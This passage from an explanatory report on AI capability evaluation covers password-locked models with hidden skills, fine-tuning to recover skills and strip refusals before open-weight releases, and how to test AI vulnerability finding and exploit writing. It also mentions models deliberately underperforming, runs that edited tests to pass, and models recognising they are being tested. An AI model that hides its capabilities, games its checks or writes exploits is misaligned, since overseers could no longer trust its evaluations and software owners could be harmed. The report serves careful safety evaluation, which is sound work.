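On the tasks other than MMLU, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more because a multiple-choice answer carries much less information than a full written solution and is easier to memorise. The locked model probably fell short on explaining faults because it could not imitate the reference explanations well. Its hidden skill came from a model that had learned by trial and error, which works better on this task than imitating those explanations. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate brought the score very close to the password score on every task.

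Poor demonstrations limited the models' performance, however many there were. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama itself but often much worse than they could with the password. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities partly by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

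They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model writes answers, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults, provided the locked model's visible answers were good enough. It did worse on mathematics. There the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-weight model that was very bad at the task, so it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. When the locked model's visible output was random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Training on mediocre demonstrations first and then switching to reinforcement learning often reached a high score sooner than reinforcement learning alone.

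Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one subject and tested them on others, and the unlocking spread surprisingly far. Training on one part of mathematics recovered the rest, and training on either code or mathematics helped with both. On MMLU, the benefit varied by subject. Skills came back even when each subject had its own password, though those locks had been weaker from the start. Training on a subject outside the locked ones, however, was not very effective.

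One objection is that a lock added by fine-tuning is probably shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on tiny models of 18 million weights, some of which they trained with the lock from the beginning. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data as unlocking the others, which was still not much. A harder objection to answer is that the team had trained the hidden skills to a high level before locking them, so those skills may have been easier to bring out than skills a model picks up incidentally in pre-training.

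*The Elicitation Game* (2025) repeated the experiment on models locked in a new way. Fine-tuning again worked best. Showing the model worked examples or writing the first words of its answer worked acceptably, but altering its internal signals while it ran did not. The 2024 experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small and its locks artificial. It showed that fine-tuning can recover a skill the model is known to have, and later work studies ordinary models.

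### Training only a hundred weights

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many weights the training could change. The idea is that a handful of weights can't store much, so if changing only those produces a large improvement, most of the skill must have been elsewhere in the model already. The experiment selected weights at random, trained only those, and compared the result with full fine-tuning:

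share of gap recovered = (score after limited training − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

If a model scores 20% before training, 80% after full fine-tuning and 50% after limited training, the limited training has recovered half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained weights increases. This pattern held across kinds of task, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and did not change when models had more computing time to answer.

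Recovering 95% of the gap by training 10,000 weights is weaker evidence that the skill was already there than the result with 100 weights, because 10,000 weights can store much more new information. At 16 bits per weight, 10,000 weights hold 20,000 bytes, or roughly 3,000 words, which is enough for some facts. 100 weights hold only 200 bytes, or about two lines of text, which is too little for a course in science. Their positions add no information because the weights were chosen at random.

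Half is the best-case recovery, so recovering less by training 100 weights does not show that the skill was absent. The study calls its method only "a potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

### Reading the result of a fine-tuning test

An evaluator can fine-tune separate copies of the model on, say, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, then test each copy on problems that are in none of the training sets. If the score jumps at 4 examples and then levels off, the skill was almost certainly latent. A slow climb is only weak evidence that the training taught the model a new skill, because the locked models also climbed slowly on MMLU, where the researchers knew that the skill was already present.

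A quick jump can also occur because the model learned from a few examples to phrase its answers in the format the scoring program requires, such as "The answer is 12". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also describe checking the measurement by training on randomly assigned answers. There is nothing general to learn from those, so the EDL should be close to zero.

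Testing a model on subjects missing from the fine-tuning data gives separate evidence of what its weights already held. If fine-tuning on ten programming examples also raises the model's chemistry score, those examples can't have taught it the chemistry.

Developers can try to make a finished model forget hazardous knowledge by training it not to produce that knowledge, a technique called unlearning. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Since those examples did not contain the hazardous knowledge, it must still have been in the weights.

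Teaching a model knowledge it never learned is much harder than restoring knowledge it has suppressed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an experiment that filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pre-training data. That model was over ten times more resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning than models protected by methods applied after pre-training. This is probably the clearest demonstration, outside experiments with artificial locks, that missing and suppressed skills respond differently to training.

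Refusals can distort the results of all these tests. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning often weakens a model's trained refusals, even when the data is harmless. A model that used to decline chemistry questions may then answer them, which raises its score even though its knowledge of chemistry has not changed. The evaluator should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers, both before and after fine-tuning.

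### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can also use fine-tuning to find out what others might do with an open-weight model, by trying to make it as dangerous as possible before they release it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI delayed the release in July for more safety testing, and that hundreds of versions with refusals removed appeared after the release.

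In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI released none of these versions. It also tracks a third risk, AI self-improvement, but the team left this out because they considered the model far from dangerous in that area.

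OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own hosted model o3, which it had already placed below the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it would presumably be below High too.

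In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. Part of the improvement over the released version came from the model no longer refusing. On one set of long-form questions, the released version scored zero because it always declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

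The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. They think a well-funded attacker working offline might accept that many failures, but someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system would not.

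OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available in open models, without advancing the frontier much.

To judge what releasing gpt-oss would add, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned version of the model with rivals that it had not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning could have made the rivals stronger, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss adds, which is an error on the cautious side.

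However, the errors tend to understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple, and that further pre-training might have added knowledge. Many of the cybersecurity failures also had little to do with security, because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon on promising approaches. Under METR's guidelines, giving up early would count as a spurious failure, so a better scaffold might well have raised these scores.

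OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight. METR judged that OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. Outside readers can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that this keeps it below High.

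### Tests of newer open-weight models

Other developers have since run similar tests. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, fine-tuned its Inkling models to draw out their worst-case capabilities and had four independent organisations test them. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that Inkling would probably add little risk, given the open models people could already download. Thinking Machines calls showing that a model does not advance the frontier "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility and ease of customisation would make harmful capabilities easier to use. That seems right, because a model can be no more capable than its rivals and still be much easier for a novice to run and adapt.

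In a joint framework from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives outsiders a chance to find a latent capability while the developer can still withhold the weights.

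None of this is standard practice yet. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ widely between developers, who have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

Comparisons with existing open models also become less reliable over time as a test of safety. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, small increases can add up to a dangerous level of capability without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

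### When a fine-tuning result is an upper bound

Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour, while simulated tampering, such as malicious fine-tuning, gives a tighter upper bound. But a fine-tuning result is also a lower bound. It can be treated as an upper bound only if no relevant attacker will elicit worse behaviour than the testers did.

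Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when this assumption is reasonable. It separates limits on what people can do with a model from limits on what the model itself might do in real use.

An evaluation team is adequately staffed if it has more skill and labour than the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and its members are probably more skilled. If somebody publishes a better fine-tuning method, the team can repeat the tests with it.

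No team can test a model with every technique that researchers will invent in the coming years, though. Redwood Research proposes forecasting these improvements and retesting at intervals, which works as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers.

OpenAI's test gives a fairly convincing limit on what its assumed adversary could do as of August 2025, because OpenAI's team had the company's best training methods and the adversary did not. METR points out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which anyone could then build on. OpenAI treated this scenario as out of scope. Tse and colleagues regard such hand-offs from skilled to unskilled users as central to the risk of open weights, since thousands of people can download a model that one capable team has modified.

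Limits on the model's own behaviour are harder to establish. The worry is that the model does better in real use than it did in the test, even after fine-tuning. Redwood Research gives three conditions for ruling this out. The model must underperform on the training tasks if it underperforms on the test tasks, the training must penalise this, and the training must then actually remove it. Any of these can fail for ordinary reasons:

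- There may be too few tasks. If an evaluator has ten and trains on five, a weakness that affects only one of the other five never comes up in training.
- Human demonstrations may be a poor guide. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. Training them to work as people do might lower their scores.
- Human graders may be unable to tell the model's best work from its mediocre work.
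- Some skills may not come from training at all. A model that keeps learning over a month-long task might do things that no short training run could bring out.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which would make all three conditions harder to verify.

Some of these objections have reasonable replies. Redwood Research itself notes that a person can spend a week preparing a demonstration of something a model does in five minutes, so human examples can stay good enough for some time after models become faster or better at ordinary work. It also argues that a test and real use often differ by only a small amount of information, so a few training steps might close the gap. The results from training 100 weights fit that argument, though they don't prove it. Evaluators can also practise on password-locked models, but this only shows whether a method recovers performance that somebody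 has already seen.

These replies are fairly persuasive for skills that people can demonstrate or a program can score, but much weaker for skills beyond what the evaluators can do or judge. For example, nobody could have written a demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview's attack on weakened AES beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skills exceed those of the demonstrators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* states that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously when people can tamper with a model.

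A report of a fine-tuning test should name the team as well as the method, budget and date. For example, the evidence supports the claim that a team using OpenAI's best training methods did not get gpt-oss-120b past o3 overall by August 2025, but not the claim that gpt-oss-120b can't be made more capable than o3.

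## Checking whether the capability came from the model, its tools or the hints it was given

A successful run combines a model, a scaffold, a prompt and usually somebody's judgment about where to look, and any of these may be the main reason it succeeded. Comparison runs can separate their effects. A sensible order is to repeat the test on older and rival models, remove the hints, remove the scaffold, count false positives, and then rule out memorised answers.

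In April 2026, a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview led several groups to run most of these checks in public. Anthropic argued that the model was far better than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could misuse) and building exploits (working attacks that use those flaws), and gave it only to selected partners. Critics replied that cheap public models could do much of the same work.

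### Older and rival models

Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with its earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked for working exploits of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway in 29 more.

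"Several hundred" is too vague to calculate a rate from, but Anthropic's system card describes a fixed version of the test with 250 runs per model, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. According to hugobowne, who transcribed the card's charts, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. Those rates equal 181 and 2 successes, about a ninetyfold difference.

Both models started from the same crashes and instructions, so the difference in their results must come mostly from the models. But the test didn't measure the ability to find flaws, since Opus 4.6 had already found them. It also left out the sandbox that normally isolates a browser from the rest of the computer, so a success was not a complete attack on a real browser.

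Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still succeeded at least partly in 85.2% of runs. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the two flaws were removed. Anthropic suspects that the model had been using its runs on flaws that it identified as promising but couldn't exploit. An older model's low score can therefore reflect a bad choice of target as well as a lack of skill. Anthropic also ran the models with extended reasoning switched off, which may have held back the older ones.

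Carlini and colleagues made a second comparison by running each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. They graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets. By the formula for null results, no level 5 crashes in 7,000 runs puts Opus 4.6's average rate below about 0.04%. Mythos Preview's observed rate was 0.14%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

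These were the developer's own tests. An outside comparison came in May from Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, who gave models 898 real flaws, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours to write an exploit. With standard defences off, the results were:

| Model | Working exploits | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% |
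| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% |

This confirms the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the increase is tenfold instead of ninetyfold, and GPT-5.5 comes fairly close. The academic authors designed the benchmark, but some of their co-authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic helped to obtain the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Each company's models ran in that company's own scaffold, so the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 isn't purely a difference between models.

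Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved half as many tasks. Its average run lasted 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It probably gave up early or declined the work, so using it as the baseline would have exaggerated Mythos Preview's lead.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found a gap on the ExploitBench benchmark. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) gives the center's scores as 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for the later Claude Opus 4.8. Some earlier comparisons had shown a much smaller gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that models were already scoring close to the maximum on many of the tests, and that some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. A comparison therefore needs a test that the stronger model can still fail and a record of which model snapshot was tested. The same requirements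 apply to later cases, such as Anthropic's retest of eight models after a directive about Claude Fable 5.

### Removing the hints

Soon after the announcement, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of what Anthropic had shown was already widely available. Fort founded AISLE, which sells AI-based vulnerability finding. He isolated the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. He then gave eight cheaper models the function, with some background on where its input comes from, and asked them to assess it. All eight recognised the flaw, including OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b.

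Anthropic's other main example, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, was harder. Gpt-oss-120b explained it fully and Kimi K2 partly, while the other six models failed. The prompt also suggested what kind of error to look for.

One objection is that giving a model the right code does most of the task for it, since FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has roughly 35,000 files to search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) raised this objection and tested it. Semgrep, which also sells security software, asked five models to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the single function. Each model tried eight times.

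When the models read whole files, no run gave a complete and correct account of a flaw as its main finding. GPT-5.4 named the right FreeBSD function first in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 named it in seven, but only after reporting something else, and it missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. When the models read only the relevant function, both identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs, and Opus 4.6 named at least two of the OpenBSD flaw's three parts each time.

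Narrowing the code helped greatly. But Semgrep's headline claim, that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", is stronger than its results support. Showing a model the function without describing the flaw is a large hint, but it doesn't give away the answer. Eight tries are also too few to rule out a substantial success rate, since a model that misses all eight could still have a true rate as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

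Neither company tested Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD found the showcased flaw and several dozen other results, for less than $20,000 in total. They don't report how many of those runs examined the relevant file. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore tell whether Mythos Preview would find the flaw on most attempts or only occasionally, or compare its success rate with Semgrep's eight misses.

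AISLE responded by no longer picking the code by hand. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that shows a cheap model every file in turn and makes it review its own findings several times. Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, and found new defects, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

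This answers much of the objection, since the scanner wasn't given a specific file to read. But it still had some help, because AISLE had tuned the prompts to the general class of flaw that includes both showcased examples, and had built the scanner knowing what Anthropic had found. Fort also reports no rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw with this method.

In his later defence, Fort cites a tracker at UC Berkeley that ranks AISLE above Anthropic in four of eight categories of published discoveries. Those counts depend on how long each organisation has been searching and how quickly others fix what it reports, as well as on how good its model is. In April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

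Human messages during a run are hints too. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 points on ExploitBench with occasional nudges from a person and 9.55 without. The nudges made little difference to its score on this benchmark, unlike in the cipher research described earlier. GPT-5.5 fell from 5.51 to 4.30 without nudges, but that run also used OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so the lack of nudges may not explain the whole drop.

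### Removing the scaffold

Taking away the whole scaffold usually settles little when the task is to write an exploit, because a model without a computer can't try one out. It is more informative to run the old and new models both with and without the scaffold, or with and without one part of it. Suppose the success rates are:

| | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 5% |
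| New model | 10% | 60% |

The new model alone adds 8 points and the scaffold alone adds 3, but together they add 58. The other 47 points come from using both together. Someone who tested the scaffold only on the old model would conclude that it is nearly useless, and someone who compared the two models only with the scaffold would credit the new model with almost all of the gain.

In the Mythos dispute, each side filled in a different part of such a table. Anthropic changed the model and kept the scaffold the same in its Firefox test. AISLE changed the scaffold but used only cheaper models. Its tests show that a better system makes cheap models much more useful, but they can't establish Fort's conclusion that a company's advantage lies in its system and not in the model, because they never included Mythos Preview.

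Results for Opus 4.6 on the OpenBSD flaw show how much the set-up can matter. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test by another firm, Vidoc Security, which put the model in an open-source coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, but had missed it in all eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 failed every time in Vidoc's set-up. The agent probably explains part of the difference between Opus 4.6's two results, but the prompts and the way Vidoc divided up the code may also have contributed.

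### Counting false positives

A model that calls every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on AISLE's first test. Testing it on code without the flaw would expose this. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They had flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, and they flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged both versions every time. Their explanations of the real flaw were largely right, but their verdicts alone did not distinguish flawed code from repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

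How much this matters depends on how rare flaws are. If a model flags a share s of flawed functions and a share f of sound ones, and a share b of all functions have a flaw, then

share of alarms that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

If a model flags every flawed function (s = 100%) and 67% of sound ones (f = 67%), and one function in a thousand is flawed, only about one alarm in 670 is real. The proportion is probably better for ordinary code, because f was measured on repaired functions, which still look a lot like the flawed ones. Even so, a model can flag every hand-picked flaw and still be useless for searching code.

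AISLE's scanner reduced false alarms by reviewing each finding several times. On the repaired file it raised a false alarm in one of 18 runs, though Fort counted only alarms about the repaired flaw. The scan of the whole kernel still left hundreds of candidates, and AISLE examined the best 30 or 40 with help from coding assistants.

clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, offers an independent check. This security blogger, who also teaches a course on such tools, ran AISLE's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and both runs failed to report the showcased flaw. The misses turned out to be mostly bad luck. On the relevant file alone, one model then caught the flaw in 17 out of 17 further scans, and the other model's finding survived review in 11 out of 14 repeats. The false positives were a bigger problem. The scanner had marked 30 of the first model's findings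 as valid, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the showcased flaw.

Adding a stage to check whether an attacker could reach the code cut those 30 findings to five. The stage also kept the showcased flaw each time clearbluejar ran the flaw through it. This is promising, but clearbluejar designed the stage after reading the same 30 findings, so it needs testing on new code.

Mythos Preview has a very low reported rate of false positives. *MobileCybench* (2026) cites a May Ars Technica article titled *Mozilla says 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos have "almost no false positives"*. Not all of this can be credited to the model, because the 112 Firefox reports from Opus 4.6, an older model, that Anthropic sent Mozilla were all genuine too. Carlini and colleagues attribute that result to a tool that detects memory errors while the program runs, so the older model's scaffold already included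 an almost perfect filter.

### Ruling out memorised answers

A model may solve a known problem by recalling a published solution. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. They therefore put more weight on flaws that nobody had reported, which a model can't have seen in its training data. Wang and colleagues use known flaws, but a second AI agent reads each successful run to check that the model exploited the intended flaw and didn't reproduce a known public exploit.

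Dates can also rule out recall from training data. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and FreeBSD published its advisory on 26 March 2026, so the 2025 weights can't contain the advisory. Without internet access, the model can't look it up either. The assurance is weaker for hosted models, whose weights can change, and for models with a search tool.

A test that was clean in April can become contaminated later. In September 2026 Anthropic was still using the Firefox 147 test and reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did much better on it than Claude Opus 5. By then the flaws had been fixed for months, so evaluators should repeat the memory check for each new model or add newer flaws.

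### What each test shows

These tests measured three skills: recognising a flaw in code that somebody else has selected, finding a flaw unaided when given the whole program, and exploiting a flaw with an attack that works.

| Test | What the test held fixed or supplied | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Firefox | Known crashes, no browser sandbox | Exploiting |
| Wang and colleagues | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Exploiting |
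| Fort, selected functions | The flawed function, background, sometimes a hint | Recognising |
| Semgrep, whole files | The right file and a request to find the flaw | Finding within one file |
| Fort, whole kernel | Every file, prompts tuned to one class of flaw | Finding, with many false alarms to review |
| Carlini and colleagues, new flaws | A whole project and a one-paragraph request | Finding unaided, sometimes exploiting |

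Read this way, the results conflict less than the arguments about them. Cheap models can recognise some of the showcased flaws, and can find some with a good scanner. No cheap model in AISLE's tests wrote and ran an exploit, and Fort himself says that exploitation may depend more on the strongest models. Anthropic's claim of a jump is best supported for exploitation.

### How close to zero was Opus 4.6?

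Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had a "near-0% success rate" at writing exploits autonomously. Wang and colleagues' 15 successes in 898 attempts are consistent with that, as are the two successes in 250 attempts on Firefox. But according to Anthropic's later account of ExploitBench, Opus 4.6 was the earliest model to get further than triggering the flaws.

Other outside results only seem contradictory. For example, on 29 March, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, researchers at the security firm Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude had a working one in about eight hours. However, the researchers started from the published advisory and sent 44 prompts, including one that pointed Claude to an earlier exploit. Calif also didn't name the version of Claude, so this can't count as a result for Opus 4.6.

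In August, Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* did name the model. The audit began in March with one prompt to Opus 4.6, used more than 25 copies of a smaller Claude model, produced 39 confirmed findings and led to three working exploits. People steered this work too, so neither case contradicts Anthropic's figure for autonomous work. But attackers can also steer a model, and the figure is weak evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do with a skilled person directing it.

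Even the autonomous success rate is less reassuring when converted to a cost per exploit. Wang and colleagues estimate that Opus 4.6 cost $21.76 per task on average, so its 898 attempts cost about $19,500, or roughly $1,300 for each of its 15 working exploits. The same calculation gives about $260 for GPT-5.5. An attacker targeting one particular program could not count on success at that price, because the model might not be able to exploit that program's flaws. This would matter less to an attacker with many possible targets. Those runs had safeguards switched off, and one reader of Calif's March post complained that Opus 4.6 had refused to write the same exploit.

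## Writing an evaluation record that can be checked later

A good evaluation record lets a stranger repeat the test or, if the developer has since withdrawn the model, interpret the old result. Calif's March post omitted the version of Claude, so its exploit can't be used as evidence about a particular model.

### The fields, with a sample record

The record below is an invented example, including the model Heron-2, the scaffold RepairKit, the testers and all the numbers. The task is the one described earlier, repairing faulty programs. The testers used 280 of their 400 programs for practice and the other 120 for the final score.

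| Field | Invented entry | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can Heron-2 repair small Python programs with one fault each? | Stops the testers from changing the question afterwards |
| Snapshot | Weights of 14 August 2026, file hash beginning 7c1e, 16-bit precision, testers' own machines | Other weights, or the same weights at lower precision, may score differently |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on, no outside filter; 2 refusals in 120 runs | A refusal lowers the score without lowering the skill |
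| Prompts | Full text attached; best of 6 wordings on the practice programs | Shows how much choice the testers had |
| Scaffold and tools | RepairKit 1.4, command line, Python, no internet | An update to the scaffold can move the score |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, default sampling | The same model may do much worse at low effort |
| Attempts | 1 scored attempt per program | One success in 20 attempts is a much easier target |
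| Token budget | 2 million per run; 11 runs reached the limit | Those 11 might have succeeded with more |
| Scoring rule (dated 1 September) | All hidden tests pass; editing or reading the tests counts as failure | Cheating can change the result |
| Result | 30 of 120, or 25% (95% interval 18–33%) | A bare percentage hides the number of tasks |
| Signs of test recognition | 9 runs mention a test in the visible reasoning; 2 of them succeeded | The model may behave differently in real use |
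| Dates | Run 2–4 September 2026, publication 15 September | Separates what the testers knew from what the public knew |
| Testers | Two named engineers at a university; no payment or review by the developer | Lets readers judge independence |
| Withheld | The 120 programs, to keep them out of training data | Readers know what they have to take on trust |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning, several copies at once, larger budgets | Limits what a low score can prove |
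| Corrections | 6 October 2026: 4 supposed successes had edited the tests. First published result: 34 of 120 (28%) | Explains why two figures are in circulation |

The snapshot of an open-weight model is easy to record because anyone can hash the file. Customers of a hosted model see only a name, but an evaluator can still log the exact name in each request, the time, and any version code in the reply. The evaluator can also ask the model a few fixed questions at the start and end of the test. If the answers change markedly, the developer may have altered the model or its safeguards in between.

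The interval in the sample covers chance variation in which programs the testers drew and how the model's runs went. It doesn't account for a bad prompt or a small budget, so a reader has to check the "not tried" row for those. That row is essential for a null result, which applies only to the methods the testers used.

The testers could make their October correction only because they had kept the transcripts. The law sets some retention periods, but testers also have a practical reason to keep transcripts for as long as anyone can run the model, because they may need to make further corrections. For open weights, that means keeping them indefinitely.

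### Why "4 hours 49 minutes" needs a version number

METR's time horizons show how far a published number can move while the weights stay the same. METR's main figure is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, instead of the 80% in AISI's cyber results. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, has the model attempt it several times, and fits a curve:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

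Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Putting those figures into the formula gives a β of about 0.59, which makes the curve very flat. Predicted success is still 43% at 8 hours and 33% at 16 hours. A few more successes or failures on long tasks therefore move the 50% point a long way, which is why METR's interval ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours.

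In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its task suite and the software that runs it. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, and for 26 of the updated ones it changed the estimate of how long a person would take. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software, to AISI's Inspect. METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in both systems, so it is possible to see roughly what each change did:

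| Tasks | Software | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | Vivaria | 289 | 104–1,285 |
| Old suite | Inspect | 270 | 106–1,258 |
| New suite | Inspect | 320 | 170–729 |

The software change lowered the estimate by 7% and the new tasks then raised it by 19%, though either shift could be partly chance, since all three estimates fall well within one another's intervals. Someone who saw an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model in December and 5 hours 20 minutes in February might think that Anthropic had improved the model, when the difference came after changes to the test.

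The revision changed some other models' time horizons more than Opus 4.5's. It raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes and cut one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Developers no longer offered some of the others to the public, so any later check of those models has to rely on the old record.

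METR revised the 320-minute figure too, on 3 March, when it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) explained later that month that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on β, which made every curve flatter than the data warranted. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine, a minor news site, had reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 before the fix, and METR's figure afterwards was 11 hours 59 minutes, a drop of 17%. A record of a time horizon therefore needs the date of the analysis as well as the date of the runs.

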